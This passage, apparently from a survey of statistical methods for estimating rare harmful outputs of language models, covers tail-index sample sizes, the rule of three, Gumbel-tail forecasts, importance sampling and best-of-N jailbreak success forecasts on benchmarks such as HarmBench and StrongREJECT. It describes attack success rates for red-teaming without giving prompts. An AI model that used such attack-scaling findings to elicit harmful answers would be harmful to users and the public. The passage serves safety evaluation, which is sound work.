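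Splitting a set by category reduces precision even more when there are many categories. Each AILuminate hazard has 1,000 prompts. With a continuous score and a separate threshold for each hazard, two models would have 50 exceedances each, and the detectable difference would be 0.56. Testing all 12 hazards with a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.74. A StrongREJECT category with 50 prompts has two or three exceedances, and a typical JailbreakBench category has at most one. Only the largest toxicity sets can be split usefully. RealToxicityPrompts has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, which give detectable differences of 0.12 and 0.06.

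### Sample sizes in earlier tail studies

The best-known tail estimates before 2026 came from larger samples than most of these sets provide. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can let a model in training get very high rewards without becoming more useful, so they studied reward models. They used the reward model Starling-7B to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

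The Hill estimate for the random sequences was about 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. The estimate for the Llama sequences never stabilized, and their scores looked approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but found only modest rewards, in text that the chat model would almost never write.

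A threshold at the 95th percentile would leave 1,500 exceedances in the first sample and 800 in the second. If the tail were exactly Pareto with ξ = 0.20, the Hill estimate from 1,500 exceedances would have a standard error of only 0.005, so bias is the main concern. Scores from a standard normal distribution have a limiting ξ of zero, but Hill estimates at the 95th percentile centre on about 0.21. The estimate also depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. A value of 0.20 is therefore no evidence of a power law, and Kwa and colleagues were right not to interpret it as such.

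A GPD fit would have made better use of these samples. By the large-sample formula, it would detect a positive ξ of 0.07 with 80% power in the first sample and 0.10 in the second. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, ξ must reach 0.24 in the second sample to be detected with the same power. The samples were large enough to rule out a clearly heavy tail near the threshold, although threshold bias would limit what the fit could establish about the far tail.

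### Failure rates and the rule of three

A set that is too small for a tail index can still limit how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each of n prompts drawn independently from the same population. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit after a clean result is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

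The 3 is −log 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With no failures in 100 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. The limit is 0.95% for 313 prompts, 0.57% for 520 and 0.025% for 12,000. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The calculation needs only pass-or-fail scores, so it works for every set in the table.

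AILuminate gives its top grade, "Excellent", to a model with at most 0.1% violating responses, and it grades single hazards by the same rule. With 1,000 prompts for a hazard, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 0.3% even if the model has no violations. Over all 12,000 prompts, a model with 12 violations would earn the grade, but its upper limit would be 0.16%. The limit falls below 0.1% only with six violations or fewer. These limits assume that the judge makes no mistakes, but Ghosh and colleagues say their judge has a high rate of false alarms.

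The unit of analysis has to match the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Four of the 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

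Comparing two failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. A comparison on the 520 AdvBench prompts has about 23% power to detect the same fall, even with a one-sided test.

### Quantiles and averages of the worst outputs

If the scores have more than two levels, a small set can also support an estimate of a high quantile. The number of scores above the true 95th percentile follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the tail. With 313 independent continuous scores, this number is between 8 and 23 about 96% of the time, so the interval from the 24th largest score to the 8th largest covers the true percentile with that probability.

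The rule of three also applies to more extreme quantiles. All n scores fall below the true 99th percentile with probability 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The largest of 299 scores is therefore a 95% upper confidence limit for the 99th percentile. The same confidence for the 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 scores. These limits don't require fitting a GPD, but they provide no information about levels beyond the sample.

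TVaR uses the sizes of the extreme scores as well as their number. According to Zhou, the TVaR rankings of Nitsure and colleagues, which used tests of stochastic dominance, disagreed with rankings by average win rate, including on toxicity benchmarks. For an exponential tail with scale σ, the standard error of TVaR at quantile level q is about

σ√((1 + q)/k),

where the extra q under the root comes from estimating the threshold. At q = 0.9, 313 prompts leave 31 exceedances and a standard error of 0.25σ. Two models then need a difference of about 1.0σ for 80% power. With 1,000 prompts the detectable difference is 0.55σ, and with 12,000 it is 0.16σ.

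If two tails differ only in the tail index ξ, TVaR is not much better at finding the difference than a GPD fit, but it also responds to the threshold and the scale. Moving an exponential tail up by σ makes outputs above any fixed high level 2.7 times as common and leaves ξ unchanged. Comparing TVaR can detect this shift with 313 prompts, while comparing tail indices would miss it at any sample size.

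When scores are unbounded and ξ is 1/2 or more, their variance is infinite, and a few outputs can dominate the TVaR estimate. For pass-or-fail scores, TVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate, because it equals that rate divided by 1 − q, capped at 1.

When each prompt has many completions, evaluators can average the highest score per prompt. Gehman and colleagues did this with 25 completions per prompt and called the average expected maximum toxicity. On non-toxic prompts it was 0.58 for GPT-1 and 0.51 for GPT-2, with a standard deviation across prompts of 0.22 for both. Because every prompt contributes to the average, about 155 prompts per model are enough to detect a 0.07 gap with 80% power. However, the average describes the worst of 25 completions, which is much less extreme than a one-in-a-million output.

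### When a clean result is evidence of a low harm rate

The rule of three gives an upper limit but does not show how strongly a clean result should change anyone's beliefs. In the July 2026 paper, Kaur compares two hypotheses: a harm rate of p and a lower rate of rp, where r = 0.5 means that the rate is half as high. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

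((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n.

With 520 prompts, p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, this factor is 0.77, so the clean result barely favours the lower rate. For rare harms, the exponent is small relative to 1/p, so the factor stays close to 1. Kaur calculates how many prompts would make a clean result informative, again with r = 0.5.

| What a clean result has to do | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
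| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts meet the first three standards for a harm rate of 1%, but none of them for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time and no failures on StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

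The standard of evidence depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a clean result has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify deployment.

For any limit N_max on the number of prompts, there is a harm rate below which no clean result can meet a given standard. If the odds have to fall to a fraction τ of their starting value, this boundary is approximately

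p_min = −log τ/(N_max(1 − r)).

With 100,000 prompts, the boundary is about one in 72,000 for halving the odds and about one in 11,000 for dividing them by 100. Kaur concludes that certifying rarer harms needs other kinds of evidence, because larger benchmarks would be impractical.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but "certifies" overstates the result. A clean AdvBench result divides the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by about 14, but a model with a 0.5% rate might still be unacceptable. Kaur also writes that at a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts. When a rate p is compared with p/2, a single failure favours the higher rate only if p is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only if p is below about 0.13%.

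All of this applies only to the harm rate on prompts like those in the set. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Dependence between prompts further weakens the evidence from a test that finds no harmful outputs.

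Active red-teaming can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at p = 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. Estimating its two success rates requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

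## From the tail index to the probability of rare outputs

Evaluators often want a tail index so they can estimate the probability of an output worse than any they have collected. Counting gives only an upper limit on this probability, because no such output has appeared. A fitted GPD gives an estimate at every level above the threshold, because σ and ξ determine the whole curve there. But the further the target level is from the threshold, the more an error in either parameter affects the estimate.

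### How the error grows

Write the target probability as e^(−L) times the probability of exceeding the threshold u. Each order of magnitude adds 2.3 to L. If ξ = 0, the target level lies Lσ above u, and small errors in the fit shift the logarithm of the estimated probability as follows:

- Overestimating σ by a fraction e raises it by Le.
- Overestimating ξ by an amount e raises it by L²e/2.

Under the large-sample theory behind Smith's formula, the relative error in σ has variance 2/k at ξ = 0, the error in ξ has variance 1/k, and their covariance is −1/k. The variance of the log estimate is therefore about

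(2L² − L³ + L⁴/4)/k,

plus 1/k because the evaluator also has to estimate the threshold's own probability, as k/N. The middle term is negative because the errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other. Far from the threshold the last term dominates, and it comes entirely from the error in ξ.

The alternative is to count the outputs above the target level. The expected count is ke^(−L), so the variance of the estimated log probability is about e^L/k. The table shows how many exceedances are needed for a standard error of log 2, or a factor of two in the probability.

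| Target, relative to the threshold | GPD, ξ estimated | GPD, ξ known to be 0 | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 120 | 46 | 210 |
| 1,000 times rarer | 700 | 100 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 times rarer | 2,500 | 180 | 21,000 |
| 1,000,000 times rarer | 14,000 | 400 | 2.1 million |

Even an exactly correct GPD reduces the number of outputs needed, compared with counting, by a factor of only about 1.7 at two orders of magnitude, 3 at three and 8 at four. These ratios don't depend on the accuracy required. The figures for counting are slightly optimistic, because they correspond to about two expected outputs above the target level, and one set in eight would contain none.

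With Zhou's sample size of 30,000 outputs and a threshold at the 95th percentile, a GPD fit with ξ near zero can estimate probabilities down to about one in 74,000 before the standard error exceeds a factor of two. Counting can estimate probabilities down to one in 14,000 within the same error limit. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the GPD fit can only go down to one in 30,000.

The saving depends on ξ. At ξ = 0.5, the three smaller targets require about 110, 370 and 830 exceedances, and the saving at four orders of magnitude rises to 25. With a heavy tail, ξ is harder to estimate, but an error in ξ shifts the log probability roughly in proportion to L instead of L². At ξ = −0.2, the saving at four orders of magnitude falls to about 4.

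Threshold bias adds further error. For normally distributed scores, extrapolating four orders of magnitude from the 95th percentile underestimates the probability by a factor of two to three.

### What knowing the family saves

Knowing ξ in advance cuts the requirement at four orders of magnitude from 2,500 exceedances to 180. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, study this kind of saving for several families of distributions. They ask how many samples put an estimate within a fraction δ of the true probability p, with a failure probability of at most δ₀. For an accuracy of 10% and 95% confidence, they give about 480/p for counting. If the data follow an exponential distribution with unknown scale, the requirement for small p is about

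2 log(2/δ₀) log²(1/p)/log²(1 + δ).

For a probability of one in a million, this is about 150,000 samples instead of 480 million. The same log²(1/p) growth applies to Pareto distributions and to normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. This growth agrees with the L²/k variance of a GPD fit when ξ is known.

They also warn against the habit of setting δ₀ at 5% when p is tiny. A cautious analyst has to allow for the 5% of cases in which the estimate may be badly wrong. If the analyst assumes that all of those cases end in disaster, the overall risk is at least 5%, whatever the estimate of p. Lowering δ₀ to one in a million removes the problem and takes only about four times as many samples.

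Ahn and colleagues' result for the GPD is much less encouraging. In simulations with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1, counting needed fewer samples than the GPD method for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁶. They note that practitioners commonly apply extreme value theory to probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², where counting may be the most reliable option.

Much of this result comes from the estimator. Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with the Hill estimator rather than maximum likelihood, choosing k by the rule of Boucheron and Thomas. They then multiplied the mean excess by 1 − ξ to get σ. The Hill estimator assumes a pure Pareto tail, so it has some bias even when the data follow a GPD exactly. Their bound for this method grows as log(1/p) to the power (1 + 2ξ)/ξ, which is 4 at ξ = 0.5 and 7 at ξ = 0.2. The proof requires ξ below 0.5 so that the variance is finite, but the simulations used ξ = 0.5, where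 the variance is infinite and the mean is hard to estimate.

Maximum likelihood should do far better in the same setting. By the large-sample formulas, it would need about 150,000 samples at p = 10⁻⁴ and 430,000 at 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.8 million and 480 million for counting. The crossover near 10⁻⁶ therefore applies to one way of fitting a GPD, not to GPD fitting in general.

In another experiment, they drew data with a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, which has a limiting ξ of 0.5 but approaches it very slowly because of the logarithm. Even with more than a billion samples, the fit did not come within 10% of a true probability of about 10⁻⁶ at any threshold they tried. Counting would have estimated that probability with a standard error of about 3%. They describe this experiment only briefly, and it used the same estimator, but the result is harder to dismiss because slow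 convergence would bias a maximum-likelihood fit too.

The choice of distribution family can matter more than the sample size. In one example, the data have mean 10 and variance 2. A normal distribution puts the probability of exceeding 16.3 at about four in a million, and a fitted generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) makes it about 1,000 times higher.

### Elicitation probabilities and the Gumbel-tail forecast

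A pass-or-fail result contains no information about the shape of a tail, but the probability of failure is continuous and varies between queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled output shows a given behaviour. It forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries from a much smaller evaluation set drawn from the same distribution. The method has five steps.

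1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of queries that exceed each one.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share as a function of ψ.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

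A straight line in step 4 means an exponential tail. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, the limiting distribution for maxima when ξ = 0. It sets ξ to 0 in advance, so the evaluator estimates only a location and a scale. With ten exceedances, an estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.32, even if the standard error formula held in so small a sample.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to produce a target sentence, calculating this directly from the models' token probabilities rather than by repeated sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, and compared these forecasts with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores ψ. The table shows the average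 error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one occurrence across all queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word instead of the whole sentence. The third uses 1,000 evaluation queries and goes up to 500,000 deployment queries.

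The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, yet Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong. Underestimates are the worse error for safety purposes, and the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

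The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with an evaluation set of 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The fit uses ten scores in both cases, so the improvement must come from a higher threshold and a shorter extrapolation, not from more exceedances.

A smaller experiment repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the average error in the probability itself was also 0.17, so the highest probabilities were probably in the tens of percent. Probabilities that high leave little room for a large error on a logarithmic scale.

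#### If the tail is not exponential

The argument for ξ = 0 is an analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more queries works like more training, which would make the highest ψ rise linearly with log n. They did not test the tail type for each forecast and list such tests as future work.

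Beating the baseline does not confirm the assumption that ξ = 0 either, because the baseline's normal distribution also has ξ = 0 in the limit. The methods differ in the data they use. The baseline is fitted to all the scores, and the Gumbel-tail method only to the top ten.

A better argument applies to elicitation probabilities close to 1, where ψ behaves like the logit, which gives most bounded distributions a limiting ξ of zero. But many of the forecasts concern probabilities far below 1, where this limit may not help much.

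To see how much error a wrong assumption causes, suppose an evaluator has 1,000 queries and sets the threshold at the top 1%, where the elicitation probability is one in a million. If σ is 0.2 on the ψ scale, the forecast elicitation probability for the top one in 100,000 queries is 3%. The table shows the true value for other tail indices, with the same threshold and σ.

| True ξ | Elicitation probability at the top one in 100,000 |
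|---|---|
| −0.32 | 0.04% |
| −0.1 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.32 | 92% |

The values of ξ in the top and bottom rows are one standard error from zero for an estimate based on ten scores. An estimate this imprecise would make the forecast useless, which is a good reason to fix ξ. But the same imprecision means we cannot tell from the ten scores whether the fixed value is wrong.

The forecasts also have no uncertainty intervals, and the deployments in the experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. All the tests assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would violate this assumption.

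### Importance sampling

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed target sentences. But taking only a few samples per query can be misleading. When Angell and colleagues took a single output for each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but less safe by 1,000 samples per query.

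Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw outputs from a modified version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and q(x) is the modified model's, the estimate from n outputs is

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An output that the modified model produces 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

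In an ideal case, half of the modified model's outputs are harmful, and all the harmful outputs have the same weight. The relative standard error with n outputs is then 1/√n, so 100 outputs give an error of 10% whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Real weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum, so the method's success depends on the choice of modified model.

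The experiments covered five open-weight models. For most queries, estimates from 1,000 outputs of the modified model agreed with those from 10,000 outputs of the original. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, a direct sample of 500 would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. The reduction could be larger for rarer outputs, but the reference sample is too small to measure it.

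That reference sample also limits how well the experiments can check the estimates. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful output on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison excludes queries whose reference sample had none, so it provides little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴. For one query to Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm with any practical number of direct samples. The estimate might be correct, or it might be too low because the modified model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

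The method needs no assumption about ξ, but it requires access to the model's weights, an accurate judge and a modified model that covers the important kinds of harmful output. Even if a model were never harmful, the estimate would be about as high as the judge's false-alarm rate.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst result on new queries. If F(t) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most t, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

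1 − F(t)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries, without fitting a tail, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. The test was probably easier than a real deployment, because a random split can put rewordings of the same original query on both sides. An F taken directly from the data assigns zero probability to anything above the highest harm probability in the evaluation set. Estimating the chance of higher values would require a tail fit or an assumption such as the one Jones and colleagues make.

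### Sampling towards extreme scores

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach much smaller probabilities with methods from statistical physics. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML. Instead of building a modified model, they shift sampling towards extreme values of a score φ. An output x appears with a probability proportional to

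e^(−λφ(x)) p(x),

where p(x) is again the original model's probability. Negative values of λ favour high scores, and λ = 0 gives the original distribution.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method changes one completion step by step. It cuts the completion, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that yields the right distribution in the long run. The researchers repeat this for a series of λ values, each reaching further into the tail, then combine all the samples and reweight them to recover the original probabilities. The score ranges for neighbouring λ values must overlap to link the far tail to ordinary outputs.

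*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests its method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. One of the scores is a standard readability index, where a high score means the text is hard to read, which is a failure for such a model. For comparison, the paper also uses 4.2 million completions sampled directly, which took roughly the same number of generated tokens. The direct sample had few or no completions in the far tail, while the new method covered the whole range. According to the paper's lay summary, eight million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion.

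By the variance formula, estimating that probability to within a factor of two would take about 6.6 million outputs if a GPD with ξ = 0 were exactly correct. The numbers are similar, but the GPD would have to hold over nearly thirteen orders of magnitude, and most of that range would contain no data. Dorman and colleagues, by contrast, have completions from the far tail and can read them.

Reading the highest-scoring completions showed that many repeated the same syllable dozens of times rather than containing difficult prose. The model assigned quite high probability to this repetition once it had started, whereas in the ordinary range, harder text tended to be less probable. The far tail therefore contained a different kind of output, which a curve fitted to moderately difficult stories could easily have missed.

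The estimates are still rough. Doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some tail probabilities by nearly 100%, and the researchers claim only that the values are probably the right order of magnitude. They also capped the readability score at 15, partly because some extreme completions made the sampling get stuck.

Instead of using a tail index, the method assumes that the score rises gradually towards the rare event, so that sampling can approach it in small steps. A pass-or-fail score doesn't rise gradually when nearly every output passes. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smooth substitute score that correlates with the behaviour of interest, but they did not test any safety behaviour. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but the evaluator must be able to restart the model partway through a completion.

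### Repeated attempts on the same query

Some evaluators want to know how many harmful queries will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast this from a small number of attempts per query. They assume that each query has a fixed success probability θ per attempt and that θ follows a Beta distribution across queries. The Beta distribution is a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of queries that have not yet succeeded is then about

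(Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. The exponent α depends on how many queries have a success probability close to zero.

This α is closely related to a tail index. A query with success probability θ needs 1/θ attempts on average. Under a Beta distribution, the chance that 1/θ exceeds t falls as t^(−α), so the average waiting time has a power-law tail with ξ = 1/α. An ordinary tail fit would use only the most resistant queries, which have the fewest successes to learn from. Feng and colleagues can use every query because they assume a Beta distribution.

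They fit α and β to the number of successes per query by maximum likelihood. Their preferred forecast starts from the success rate already observed after n attempts:

rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n)(n/N)^α.

If 80% of queries have succeeded after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 92%.

The main test used 159 HarmBench queries, three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per query, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6 points in the worst of the twelve combinations. A simpler forecast that treats each query's observed success rate as exact was off by 12.04 points on average. It tends to predict too low a rate because it gives any query with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding.

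The number of queries matters as well as the number of attempts, because the variance of the α estimate is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Feng and colleagues found that the average error rose from about 1.7 points with all 159 queries to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. They also found that one attack method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after fifteen, so ranking methods by single attempts can be misleading.

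These forecasts extend only ten times beyond the data, and most of the success rates were already high, so the forecasts' accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would predict events with a probability of one in a million. A longer forecast depends more on the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, where 100 attempts per query provide little information.

The Beta distribution also implies that every query succeeds eventually. In the example with α = 0.4, the forecast for a million attempts is 99.5%. If half of the queries that failed in all of the first 100 attempts can never succeed, the true rate cannot rise above 90%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of queries has zero probability of success. But a query with a success probability of one in 100,000 also fails 100 times in a row 99.9% of the time, so the evaluator would need far more attempts to estimate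 that share.
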